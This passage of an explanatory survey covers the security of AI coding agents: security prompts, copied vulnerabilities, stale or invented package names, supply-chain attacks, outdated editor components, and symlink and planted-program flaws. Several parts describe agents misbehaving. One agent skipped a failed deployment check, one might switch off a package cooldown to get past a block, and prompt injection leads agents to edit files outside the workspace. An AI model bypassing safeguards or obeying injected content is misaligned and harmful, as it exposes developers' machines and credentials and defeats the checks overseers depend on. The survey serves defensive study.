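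Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had Claude Code and Codex each build 100 new web applications twice, once with and once without an added paragraph requiring specific protections, such as hashed passwords and secure session cookies. Scanners reported about 20 findings per application without the paragraph and between 13 and 14 with it. High-severity findings in the agents' own code fell from 103 to 54.

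The same paragraph raised the number of packages that the applications declared from about three to more than six. High-severity warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344, which increased the total number of high-severity findings. Agents seem to have treated some of the requirements as features to build. Among JavaScript applications with no user accounts, 95% included a login or session package when the prompt contained the paragraph, compared with 45% without it. Asking only for the protections that an application needs should avoid some of this. All of these figures count scanner reports, which nobody confirmed as exploitable flaws.

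Andročec expects such instructions to help less in existing projects, where earlier developers have already set many of the defaults. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence for this. It presents the Carnegie Mellon benchmark that Endor Labs described, which is built from 186 feature requests in real Python projects. Naming the exact class of flaw to avoid improved security on this benchmark but reduced the share of working solutions by about seven percentage points.

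That expectation now looks too pessimistic for the strongest models, which improved greatly in existing projects in both the ETH Zurich study and the tests by Wu and colleagues. Model quality may explain much of the disagreement between studies. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained almost nothing from the sentence that nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The survey *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Iha et al., 2026) concludes that security prompts change the types of weakness without reliably reducing their density, but it cites only one earlier study for this.

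### From the experiments to real code bases

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* gives strong evidence that agents copy flaws, but much weaker evidence about how often they do so in ordinary work.

Each C and C++ task required similar code elsewhere in the project, which many real tasks lack. The researchers began with 1,507 known flaws and kept the 804 whose fix changed a single function. Automatic matching found similar code for 253 of these, and the researchers reviewed about 50 by hand and kept 20. If the rest passed at the same rate, only about one in eight of the 804 flaws would be suitable. The average gap of 35.4 points applies to tasks with similar code elsewhere in the project, and it would presumably be smaller across all new code.

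The edited versions may also be more uniform than real projects. The researchers made mostly secure projects insecure by removing the protection from the similar passages that had it. A developer's project may contain both safe and unsafe versions of the same operation, and the study did not vary the mix to find out which version agents copy.

Each C or C++ task tested for only one flaw, using one crashing input, so an output could pass and still contain a different flaw. The researchers also counted any program that built successfully as working, so a rate of 91% doesn't mean that 91 of the 100 programs did their job correctly. The same rules applied to both versions of each project, so these limitations affect the absolute rates more than the difference between versions.

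Agents might also have remembered the original code from training. GLM 5.3 mentioned such a memory in 64% of its reasoning records, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source in half of its runs, though it had no network access. Memory alone cannot explain the gap, because the same model attempted both versions, but it could matter more in other settings. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. Someone who finds an old flaw in an agent's code may therefore be unable to tell whether the agent copied it from the existing code base or remembered it from training.

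The same benchmark gives indirect evidence that agents copy flaws from the surrounding code. The share of code that was both working and secure stayed level or rose when agents rebuilt a larger part of the project instead of one function, although one might expect more security mistakes in larger jobs. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a small gap follows the structure around it and so recreates the old flaw, while an agent with more to write can choose its own checks. They did not test this, and three of the models did worst on the middle-sized task, which does not fit a simple version of the explanation.

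The largest claim in the ETH Zurich study is that copied flaws can multiply over time. If an agent copies a flaw and the team accepts the change, the next agent has two bad examples to follow. The results make this plausible, since more insecure neighbours had a larger effect. But the experiments cover only one step of this process, and in a real team a reviewer or scanner may catch the flaw before it becomes an example. The researchers advise developers to fix old flaws, partly with the help of AI tools, before giving agents new work. The gains from secure neighbours suggest that each repair could also improve the code that agents write later.

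### Whether a corrected flaw comes back

*PRECEPT*, a November 2026 study led by the University at Buffalo, tested whether a coding agent that has just fixed a missing limit on resource use adds one the next time, as a developer should. The study used the harnesses of Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, but all three ran the same small open model, Qwen3.6, so the results are weak evidence about the models that OpenAI and Anthropic normally supply.

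Each of 14 sequences began with a Python task on which the agents had written working but insecure code. The agent saw the failing security tests and tried to fix the code, succeeding in 85.7% of cases. It later received another task prone to the same class of flaw. When this task came in a new session, agents wrote that flaw in 26.7% of runs, almost the same rate as agents that had never made the correction (27.5%).

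While the correction remained in the conversation, the flaw appeared in 13.9% of runs on a close variant of the original task, instead of 36.7%. The correction made no improvement on a different task with the same class of flaw. The agents seem to have applied the specific fix without generalizing from it.

Memory files did not solve this by themselves. No agent recorded the correction unless asked. When asked, agents wrote a note in 28 of 36 cases, but 13 of the notes tied the lesson to function or field names from the original task. The notes worked well on close variants of that task and had no clear effect on other tasks. Each task had its own workspace, so later agents could not copy the corrected code. In a continuing project it would be available, and the ETH Zurich results suggest that later agents might follow it.

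The researchers also varied how specific the security instructions were, this time without any earlier correction. Several instructions came from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance.

| Guidance in the prompt | Runs with working code that had the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 OWASP secure coding principles | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant OWASP principles | 23.3% |
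| The relevant principle, restated for that kind of code | 16.7% |
| Instructions written for the exact task | 6.9% |

Only the last two kinds of guidance made a statistically clear difference. For a flaw involving unlimited resource use, one of the published principles is to validate the length of data. The restated version is to limit both the number of entries and the size of each one when a program saves users' data in a shared store. The restated version is easier to act on because it describes when the check is needed. Instructions for the exact task work even better, but whoever writes them has to know about the flaw in advance.

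*PRECEPT* is also the name of the system that the researchers built to produce guidance of the restated kind automatically. It keeps a library of principles that the agent reads in every session, starting with published ones, and improves the library in a cycle:

1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks with the current library.
2. A second set of agents looks for the cause of each failure. A principle may be missing, or the agent may have left it unread, misapplied it or enforced it so strictly that the program rejects valid input.
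3. These agents draft a change that states where the principle applies, what the code must check and what it must still allow.
4. The system tests the change in fresh runs and keeps it only if the results improve without a clear loss of working code.

The same class of flaw appeared in 11.5% of runs when agents had the finished library at the later task, compared with 15.0% when they had their own notes and 26.7% after a correction alone. On unfamiliar groups of tasks, the share of working code that was secure rose from about 80% to between 97% and 98.5%. Only about half of all the code worked, so the share of all code that both worked and was secure rose less, from 41.7% to 50.6% for Codex.

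Some principles were too broad. From tasks about exposed data, the system had learned a principle for filling in text templates, which Codex also applied to web-page templates with a different format. The share of working code on those tasks fell from 69% to 46%. Developing a library took at least 35,600 agent runs for each harness, and using it roughly doubled the amount of text the model had to read.

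The method showed no benefit in real projects. On 48 test tasks from the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, Codex wrote secure, working code in 6.9% of runs, both with no guidance and with a library developed on similar tasks. This was one short experiment with one small model, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but the failures suggest real obstacles. About half of the tasks the researchers examined required knowledge of how the particular project enforces security. In a task from the template software Jinja, Codex followed the principle and protected the values of web-page attributes, but the vulnerability was in the attributes' names.

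The agent may also have read the guidance too long before it edited the code. The median run in a real project involved 108 tool calls, compared with nine on the small Python tasks, and the library made up only 0.11% of the text that the model read. Most edits came long after the agent had last opened a principle. The researchers plan to test whether showing the relevant principle at each edit would help.

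## Outdated and vulnerable packages

An agent can also bring in a flaw with a single line that names someone else's software. Suppose the developer of the online shop now wants the monthly sales report as a spreadsheet file. The agent is unlikely to write code for that file format from scratch, so it adds a dependency:

1. It recalls the name of a package that produces spreadsheets, and perhaps a version number.
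2. It writes both into the manifest, the file that lists a project's dependencies.
3. The package manager finds the name in a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, and downloads the package along with any others it needs.

The remembered version may be years old or contain a published vulnerability. The name may belong to no real package, so an attacker can register it. Even the newest version of a real package may be malicious. (Old components inside the agent's own software are a separate problem.)

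The security firm Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, usually without anyone reviewing the package or its maintainer. The estimate is based on data from dozens of organisations and appears in Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026).

### Versions remembered from training

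A model's training data includes version numbers only up to a certain date, but developers keep releasing new versions of packages. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, measured how often agents declare a stale version requirement, meaning one that excludes the newest stable release. For example, "exactly 2.31" becomes stale when 2.34 comes out, while "2.31 or later" does not.

The study used 60 tasks, ten for each of six package ecosystems. Each task asked for a feature without mentioning packages. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each attempted every task three times. The table covers the runs in which the agent used the expected package.

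| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as tests, accounts for most of the stale versions. Without it, the share of stale versions falls to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. GitHub Actions has no install command, so the agents typed versions from memory, such as version 4 of a common component whose latest release was 7.0.1. For npm and PyPI packages, they mostly ran install commands, which pick the newest release. In the Maven tasks, Opus checked the registry first in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14. Whether an agent looks up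 the version seems to matter more than how much it remembers.

Projects sometimes need an outdated version. Both agents chose an old release of the Kotlin language for a project that had to run on Java 7, which newer releases do not support. Also, not every outdated version is vulnerable, and the study did not count how many were.

### Versions with known vulnerabilities

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in 2,807 popular GitHub projects. It checked each added or updated version against a vulnerability database and counted only flaws that were public before the pull request opened. The agents' changes came from the same 2024–25 pull requests that Kraishan searched for security smells.

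| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Version already known to be vulnerable | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable choices with a safe version available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable choices whose repair needs a major upgrade | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerabilities fixed minus vulnerabilities introduced | –98 | +1,316 |

Agents chose package versions with known vulnerabilities about 1.5 times as often as people did, although both did so rarely. The database check cannot show whether a project used the vulnerable part of a package, so some of these choices may have been harmless.

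The difference in repairs may matter more. Many packages number their releases in three parts, as in 4.2.1. By convention, the last number changes for bug fixes, the middle number for new features, and the first number for changes that may break existing code. A team can often install a bug-fix release by changing the version number and running its tests. A major upgrade may force the team to rewrite every part of the program that uses the package, which gives it more reason to keep running the vulnerable version.

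Outdated training data could explain why agents so often choose package versions that need a major upgrade, though the study did not test this. Choosing a newer major version is easiest when the agent first adds the package, before any code depends on the old version.

The last row of the table is a poor measure of whether people or agents handle dependencies better. People changed almost ten dependencies per pull request on average and agents fewer than two, so the human sample probably includes large maintenance jobs meant to install fixes. People introduced more vulnerable versions, about ten per 100 pull requests compared with fewer than three for agents. Singla and colleagues do not know whether the two groups had similar tasks, and they treat the human figures only as context.

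### Asking for the latest version or enforcing it

The simplest remedy is to instruct the coding assistant to use current packages. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) publishes sample instructions that developers can give their assistants, such as "prefer the latest stable release". But a model's training data doesn't include later releases, so this instruction works only if it leads the agent to look up the current version. The sample also includes an instruction not to add hallucinated packages, which is little help when the model fails to detect that a package is hallucinated.

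YUL, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built, puts the check in the harness. It uses a hook, a program that the harness runs at a fixed point in the agent loop whatever the model decides:

1. The agent tries to edit a manifest or run an install command that names a version.
2. YUL intercepts the action before it takes effect and looks up each package in its registry.
3. It blocks an exact version older than the newest release, a range that excludes the newest release, or a package that does not exist.
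4. The agent receives a message giving the version to use, or asking for a real package in place of an invented one.
5. The agent tries again, and YUL checks the new attempt in the same way.

With YUL installed, Opus ended on the newest release in 39 of the 42 runs that began with a stale version (93%), and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54 (96%). GitHub Actions again accounts for most of these runs. In the other ecosystems, YUL corrected 10 of 13 stale runs for Opus and all 25 for DeepSeek.

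Two of the three failures with Opus involved an unusual part of a Rust manifest that YUL does not read. In the third, Opus kept an older version for compatibility, which may have been the right choice. Both failures with DeepSeek occurred because the model treated YUL's message as untrustworthy. The suggested releases were new to it, and in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs it described the message as a possible prompt injection. OpenCode returned the message as an ordinary tool error, whereas Claude Code labels such messages as hook feedback and instructs the model to treat them as coming from the user. A harness that adds this kind of check therefore needs to show the model where the correction comes from.

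The study did not measure the added time or text processing, but each blocked attempt needs at least one more pass through the loop, and each check needs a registry lookup. YUL also limits flexibility by requiring the newest release even when an older one is safe and fits the project better.

Sharma and colleagues argue that prompting is too weak, but they didn't test agents that had only the OpenSSF instruction, so their results show that enforcement works but not how much better it works than a good prompt. A specific instruction, such as always adding Rust packages with the standard install command, might prevent many of the same errors with little effort, but only the hook would still work when the model ignored the instruction.

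### Package names that do not exist

A model can also invent a plausible package name. The installation fails if nobody has registered the name, and the agent can then look for another package. But if an attacker has registered it, the agent installs the attacker's code on the developer's machine. Researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered almost 40,000 Python and JavaScript questions, and Churilov checked the packages named in the answers against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions referred to packages that did not exist when the model answered. Every model had a higher rate of nonexistent packages in Python than in JavaScript.

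Churilov took the prompts from an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues. In that study, the 2024 commercial models invented 5.2% of their package mentions on average, and the open-source ones invented 21.7%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in Churilov's test, invented 4.8%. The lowest rate has hardly changed, however. It was 3.6% for GPT-4 Turbo in the earlier study and 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the new one.

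All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. More than half of those names differed from a real package's name by one character. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned informal names from the same tutorials, or may apply a naming convention where it does not hold.

Attackers do not seem to have exploited this much so far. People registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Most of the other registered packages have not been inspected, and researchers may have registered some of them to keep the names from attackers. If models mention the registered names about as often as the other invented names, roughly one in 2,000 package mentions would refer to a registered one. The models also suggested at least 23 names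 that once belonged to packages containing malware, which the registries later removed.

These figures describe models answering from memory. Churilov did not test agents that can search a registry, which should make fewer such errors. But a search shows only that a package exists. YUL would block an invented name only until an attacker registered it. A list of approved packages is stronger protection, since registering a package does not add it to the list.

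Bloom found that an attacker could publish new versions of more than 1,500 genuine npm packages by claiming GitHub project names that their maintainers had abandoned. GitHub, which owns npm, says it has fixed the flaw.

### When the newest release is malicious

YUL and the OpenSSF advice both assume that the newest version of a package is the safest. That assumption fails when an attacker takes over a legitimate package and publishes a malicious release.

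One such release appeared on 8 October 2026 in the npm package for Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in isolated environments. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), the malicious code ran automatically during installation and searched for access tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and the configuration files of AI tools. Tensorlake's isolation did not protect developers, because they install the package on their own machines. Researchers detected the release about 11 minutes after publication.

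During those minutes, an agent that followed the good habit from the npm tasks and ran the install command without a version number would have installed the poisoned release. Typing an old version from memory would have avoided it.

Other recent attacks lasted longer, but only by hours:

- In March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a widely used npm package. They were available for about three hours, according to Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *axios npm supply chain compromise*.
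- A poisoned version of LiteLLM, a Python package, stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes in October, as Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports.
- In November, PyPI isolated a malicious version of Microsoft's Agent Framework after 31 minutes. A second one appeared two minutes later and lasted about eight, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*.

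A one-day wait would have avoided all of these releases. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* argues more broadly for waiting, citing a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. It also notes that waiting does little against malicious code that lies dormant or a maintainer who sabotages a package.

Waiting a few days may also be less effective than the well-known incidents suggest, because popular packages attract the most scrutiny. The wait only helps if someone finds the malware in that time. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages from a campaign that began in August 2023.

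Even if everyone waited to adopt new releases, security researchers and automated scanners could still discover attacks, because they examine releases without relying on them in a product. The quick detection of the Tensorlake release suggests that this can work, at least for packages that someone is watching.

### How long to wait

Waiting also delays fixes. Attackers can learn from a security fix where the old version was weak, and they can now exploit that weakness very quickly. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google and its security firm Mandiant found at least one operation that turns a new patch into a working attack without human help.

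Current guidance therefore treats security fixes differently from ordinary updates. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping dependencies current, has by default waited three days before proposing an ordinary update, but it still proposes security updates immediately (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Many projects prefer a longer wait. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that seven days was the most common setting among popular projects that chose a waiting period before it became the default.

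Dependabot's exception for security fixes applies only after someone publishes an advisory about the flaw. If the fixed version comes out first, it is delayed like any other release.

A three-day wait is short compared with existing delays in adopting fixes. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how soon Java projects adopted fixed releases. Even with Dependabot's security updates, 63.8% of adoptions came more than 30 days after the release, and 46.9% came more than 90 days after. For projects like these, installing proposed fixes promptly would reduce delays more than shortening the wait would.

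Dependabot's wait applies only to the pull requests it opens, so it does not affect an agent that runs an install command itself. Making the agent wait too requires a setting in the package manager. Robert notes that since April 2026, pnpm, an alternative to npm, has by default refused versions less than 24 hours old. A similar setting in npm is off by default.

Turning on the waiting period for new package versions can block a needed fix. When the patched version is too new, npm leaves the vulnerable one in place and warns the user, who can then exempt that package from the wait. An agent working alone should pass this warning on. But it could instead switch the setting off to get past the block, much as the agent in Anthropic's log skipped a failed deployment check.

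A company can make the wait harder to bypass by enforcing it outside the developer's machine. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a server between the company and the public registries that withholds new npm and PyPI releases for seven days. The server blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days, and the ones Jurković examined were all normal releases. Most releases blocked by such a rule will be harmless, but usually the only drawback is that a developer gets a new version a week later.

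A waiting period conflicts with YUL, which could require a release published an hour ago that the package manager would then block. A better rule for agents might be to install the newest release that is at least a few days old and has no known vulnerability, but to install published security fixes immediately. This would keep YUL's main advantage, the registry lookup, without requiring the very latest version. No study has yet tested such a rule with coding agents.

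### Lock files and install scripts

A lock file records the exact version of every package in a project, including those required by other packages. Later installations can reuse those versions even if the manifest would accept a newer release. SANS, a security training organisation, says companies were protected from the axios attack if a lock file held them to an earlier version or their build systems blocked install scripts, the code that some packages run during installation.

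Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm has blocked these scripts unless the project allows them, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced. Blocking them would stop malware that starts the way Tensorlake's did, but not the malicious LiteLLM and Agent Framework releases, which needed no install script because they ran whenever Python started. Limiting network access during installation can reduce the damage further.

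A lock file gives the least protection when an agent adds a package for the first time. The spreadsheet package is not yet in the file, so the package manager chooses and records versions of it and everything it needs. If one of those versions is poisoned, or is old and vulnerable, the lock file will reproduce it on every other machine until someone notices. Because the single line the agent added to the manifest may have brought in dozens of packages that nobody chose, a reviewer should also read the agent's changes to the lock file.

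## Unpatched components and old system flaws inside the tools

Coding agents depend on third-party software. Cursor and Windsurf, two code editors with built-in agents, each contain a web browser engine, and every agent relies on the operating system to find files and start programs. Old flaws in the browser engine or the operating system can expose a developer's machine even when the model makes no mistake.

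### How a browser engine reaches a code editor

The browser engine in Cursor and Windsurf comes through a chain of products:

1. Chromium is Google's open-source browser project and the basis of Chrome. It includes V8, the engine that runs JavaScript.
2. Electron packages Chromium with other software so that developers can build desktop programs from web technology.
3. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, runs on Electron.
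4. Cursor and Windsurf are forks of VS Code, which means that their makers copied its source code and added their own changes.

A fix for a Chromium flaw passes through several projects before it reaches users of a VS Code fork, and each one adds delay. After Google fixes the flaw, Electron's developers have to include the fix in a release, and Microsoft has to move VS Code to that release. The fork's maker then has to combine the new version with its own changes and test the result. Until the fork is updated, its users still have the flaw, and attackers can study the public fix.

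A fork also has to keep up with frequent updates to the original. VS Code went through five versions, 1.123 to 1.127, in June and early July 2026 (GitHub, 2026).

Some of the delay is deliberate. In the forum thread *Please bump the underlying VS Code Extension API / Electron version*, Cursor's staff explain that they follow VS Code's Electron version because any Chromium change can break things, and Microsoft runs into the problems first. Cursor once moved to Electron 42 before VS Code did and had to go back because of bugs in Electron.

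### The 94 known flaws of October 2025

In October 2025, OX Security's *Forked and Forgotten* reported that Cursor had last updated Chromium on 21 March, and that at least 94 CVEs affecting its version had appeared since. Windsurf used an equally old version. OX, which sells security products, contacted both companies on 12 October, 205 days after the update.

OX tested one of the 94 flaws, a V8 bug that Google had already fixed. A web page that exploited it crashed the newest versions of Cursor and Windsurf. The same attack worked on an old version of VS Code but failed on the current one, which is good evidence that the outdated Chromium caused the crashes.

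Windsurf did not reply to OX. Cursor replied that it considered users crashing their own editor out of scope. After press coverage, Cursor's security team acknowledged in the forum thread *Fix your know 94 vulnerabilities you selfish devs* that the editor had inherited published Chromium flaws, and said it expected to ship fixes by the end of October. The team said it had found no way to exploit the flaws unless the user did something, such as following a link and approving a prompt.

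The 94 CVEs may not all be usable in attacks, because an editor may never run the part of Chromium that contains a given flaw. OX Security itself noted in an earlier analysis that a browser vulnerability might not apply to a desktop program. Where a flaw applies, the attacker still has to get hostile content into the editor and may need a second flaw to escape the browser's own restrictions. OX calls all 94 exploitable but demonstrated only a crash. It argues that the same memory error could let an attacker run code, which is plausible for this type of flaw but has not been demonstrated in either editor.

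The old Chromium version was still a serious weakness. OX's earlier analysis had counted at least 80 known vulnerabilities in it, including five that attackers had already exploited.

Cursor's point about user action may also be less convincing as agents start to browse on their own. VS Code now has browser tools that let an agent open web pages, and they are on by default. Cursor said in 2025 that its browser actions needed approval by default, so its protection depended on the user recognising a bad request.

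### Which versions the editors ship now

Cursor updated Chromium several times over the following year. The dates below come from version details that users often paste into bug reports on its forum.

| Cursor build | Date of build | Chromium version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7.53 | 20 October 2025 | 132 |
| 2.3.41 | 16 January 2026 | 138 |
| 2.4.21 | 22 January 2026 | 142 |
| 3.9.16 | 27 June 2026 | 144 |
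| 3.19.7 | 2 September 2026 | 148 |

The January builds appear in *Getting Electron quit unexpectedly error recently* and *Chat failed to fully load*. The June build appears in SFR's *Window.print() crashes cursor*. For the September build, *IDE crashes with clean-exit during Agent loop after 3.19.7* lists only Electron 42, which uses Chromium 148 according to Electron's release notes.

Chromium 138 fixed the flaw that OX had tested, but by July 2026 Cursor was behind again. It used Chromium 144, while the newest Electron contained 150. OX had measured the same gap of six major versions in its first analysis. The comparison is slightly unfair to Cursor because VS Code itself was moving only to Electron 42, which Cursor reached by September.

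Google's own editor, Antigravity, had a similar delay, even though Google also develops Chromium. Antigravity is also built on VS Code's source, and a user reported in *Fatal DI Crash on Clean Install / Update* that it still contained Chromium 142 in May 2026.

According to Real Python's *Devin Desktop*, Cognition renamed its Windsurf editor in June 2026. On 8 November, Cognition (2026) moved the editor to VS Code 1.141.2 and Electron 43.8.3, with Chromium security fixes. Cursor was still on VS Code 1.128 in October, when a user reported that the newest version was 1.134.

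These version numbers do not show exactly which fixes are missing. Cursor's staff say they continuously backport security fixes, copying individual fixes into the older version they ship. Cursor's VS Code version also stayed at 1.128 between July and October while its Chromium version moved from 144 to 148, so a user who checked only the VS Code version would have missed the more important change.

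However, some fixes arrive slowly. The report *Element with id X is already registered* found that a Cursor build from May 2026 still lacked a fix that Microsoft had made to VS Code in December 2025. The bug affected how lists were displayed and was not a security flaw, so it may have had a lower priority.

### Old system behaviour that agents make dangerous again

Other weaknesses come from the way operating systems have handled files and programs for decades.

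A symbolic link is a file that points to another location. When a program opens the link, the operating system opens the target instead. Links let several projects share one settings file, but a link inside a project can also point to a private file elsewhere in the user's account. A program that checks only the link's name will treat the target as a file inside the project.

A second weakness arises when a program starts another by name and leaves the operating system to find it. On Windows, the default search can look in the current folder before the trusted system folders. If the current folder is a downloaded project, the project can include its own program with the expected name, which then runs with the user's permissions.

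In a check-then-use flaw, a file can change after a program checks that it is safe but before the program uses it. An agent may leave a long time for this to happen because it can take many steps between reading a file and acting on it.

In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers and found a similar mistake in several parts of these tools. A file, a permission or a connected tool passes one check and stays trusted after it changes. One of the surveyed papers tested a remedy that combined rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes, and merging the check and the action into one step. In tests on 66 tasks, the remedy only reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

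Ordinary programs have long had safeguards against these behaviours, often added after serious incidents. Agents bring back the risk because an attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent open a planted link, without having to persuade the developer. The developer sees only a short description of the proposed action, which may name the link but not its target.

### GhostApproval and misleading prompts

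In July 2026, *GhostApproval*, by the security vendor Wiz, reported that six coding assistants followed symbolic links out of the workspace. A malicious project could get the agent to change sensitive files elsewhere in the user's account, and in the worst case the attacker could then log in to the machine remotely. Wiz had told the assistants' makers about the flaw between February and March.

The assistants differed in what they showed the user:

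| Assistant | What the user saw | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button after the change | Fixed on 27 May |
| Cursor | The link's name | Fixed in version 3.0, released on 2 April |
| Google Antigravity | The link's name | Fixed on 22 May |
| Claude Code | The link's name | Rejected the report, but later versions show a warning |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons after the change | Acknowledged the report on 23 June; no fix by 8 July |
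| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged the report on 24 February; no fix by 8 July |

Windsurf's buttons looked like a permission prompt, but they appeared after the agent had changed the file and could only undo the change. Undoing a change to a login file may come too late if the attacker has already used it.

In several tests, the model detected the real target. Claude Code's reasoning identified the file as a symbolic link to a settings file, but the permission prompt showed only the harmless name inside the project. The harness had no step that passed this information from the model's reasoning to the prompt.

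Cursor's flaw also came from how it handled a failed check. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-50549*, Cursor tried to work out the real destination before writing a file, but when this failed, it used the original path and wrote the file without asking. If a security check fails, the tool should refuse the action, because an attacker may be able to cause the failure.

Researchers at another security vendor, Cato, found the same flaw. Ravia (2026), in *DuneSlide*, rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10 and shows that a prompt injection could reach it without the user clicking anything. The fix was available three months before either report appeared. The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) dates the fixed version, 3.0, to 2 April, about five weeks after Wiz contacted Cursor. Google and Amazon each took about twelve weeks to release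 fixes.

A fix for file edits may not cover every way of changing a file. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) showed in May that an agent could bypass the protections on its editing tool by following a link while running an ordinary copy command. Adversa, also a security vendor, made the attack work in six command-line agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. The user had to approve the copy, but automated test servers often approve such commands themselves, in which case the attack needed no human action.

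### A planted program in Cursor

On 14 July 2026, Mindgard published a flaw in Cursor that could be exploited without an agent or a prompt injection. When Cursor opened a project on Windows, it looked for the version-control program Git in several places, including the project folder. If that folder contained a hostile program with Git's name, Cursor would run it without asking, repeatedly while the project stayed open. According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, the program ran with all the user's rights.

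Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told The Hacker News (2026) that Cursor introduced this flaw after copying VS Code's code, and that VS Code itself does not behave this way. Other developers already knew how to avoid this type of mistake. Git Credential Manager Core, a tool that stores logins for Git, had to fix almost the same problem in 2020.

Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI products, had reported the flaw on 15 December 2025. Cursor's security chief replied a month later that an automated invitation to the company's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers who report flaws, had failed. HackerOne, the firm that handles the reports, closed the case as out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened the case and reproduced the flaw. Mindgard asked for news in February, March and April but received no substantive answer, so it published the details after seven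 months.

Mindgard last confirmed the flaw on 30 April, in version 3.2.16, and did not test the version current in July. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a customer cites press reports in which Cursor said it had addressed the problem on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. Cursor's own post at the time did not name a fixed version.

The confirmation came in August, in an update to Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026). Cursor now finds Git at a full, validated path and rejects any copy in the project folder or the folders above it. The company tells users to install version 3.13.25 or later. By then the flaw also had an official entry. *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives its severity as 8.8 out of 10.

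Other tools had the same weakness. Cymulate's *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* describes it in several agents on Windows. The Hacker News lists the responses as of early June:

- GitHub paid for the report on Copilot's command-line tool but rated the flaw as low severity.
- Google accepted the report on Gemini CLI but had not released a fix.
- OpenAI closed the report on the Codex desktop app, reasoning that anyone who could replace Git already had access to the system.
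- Cursor closed a separate report on its command-line tool because the attack needed a malicious program to be present.

OpenAI's reason does not fit the reported attack. The planted copy of Git arrived with the downloaded project, so the attacker did not have to replace the real one.

### Whether trusting a folder settles the matter

The vendors disagree about who is responsible when a developer opens a malicious project. Amazon, Cursor and Google treated Wiz's finding as a vulnerability and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks it designs the product to resist. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before a session starts, and the user in Wiz's test had said yes and then approved the edit.

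Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a project can already run code through its tests and build scripts. A developer who trusts a malicious project is therefore in danger no matter how carefully the agent handles links. No tool can remove that danger without refusing to run the project.

Rashidi describes two flaws in Claude Code that took effect before the user made a decision. One could run a project's code before the user answered the trust question, and the other could send out data, including the user's Anthropic keys. Anthropic fixed them in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65. In a June 2026 case, four tools trusted a shared Windows folder where any user of the computer could leave commands for the others. In *CVE-2026-35603*, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026) singled out Anthropic as the most responsible of the vendors.

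Wiz replies that consent requires accurate information. A user who approves a change to a project's settings has not agreed to a change in the file that controls remote logins.

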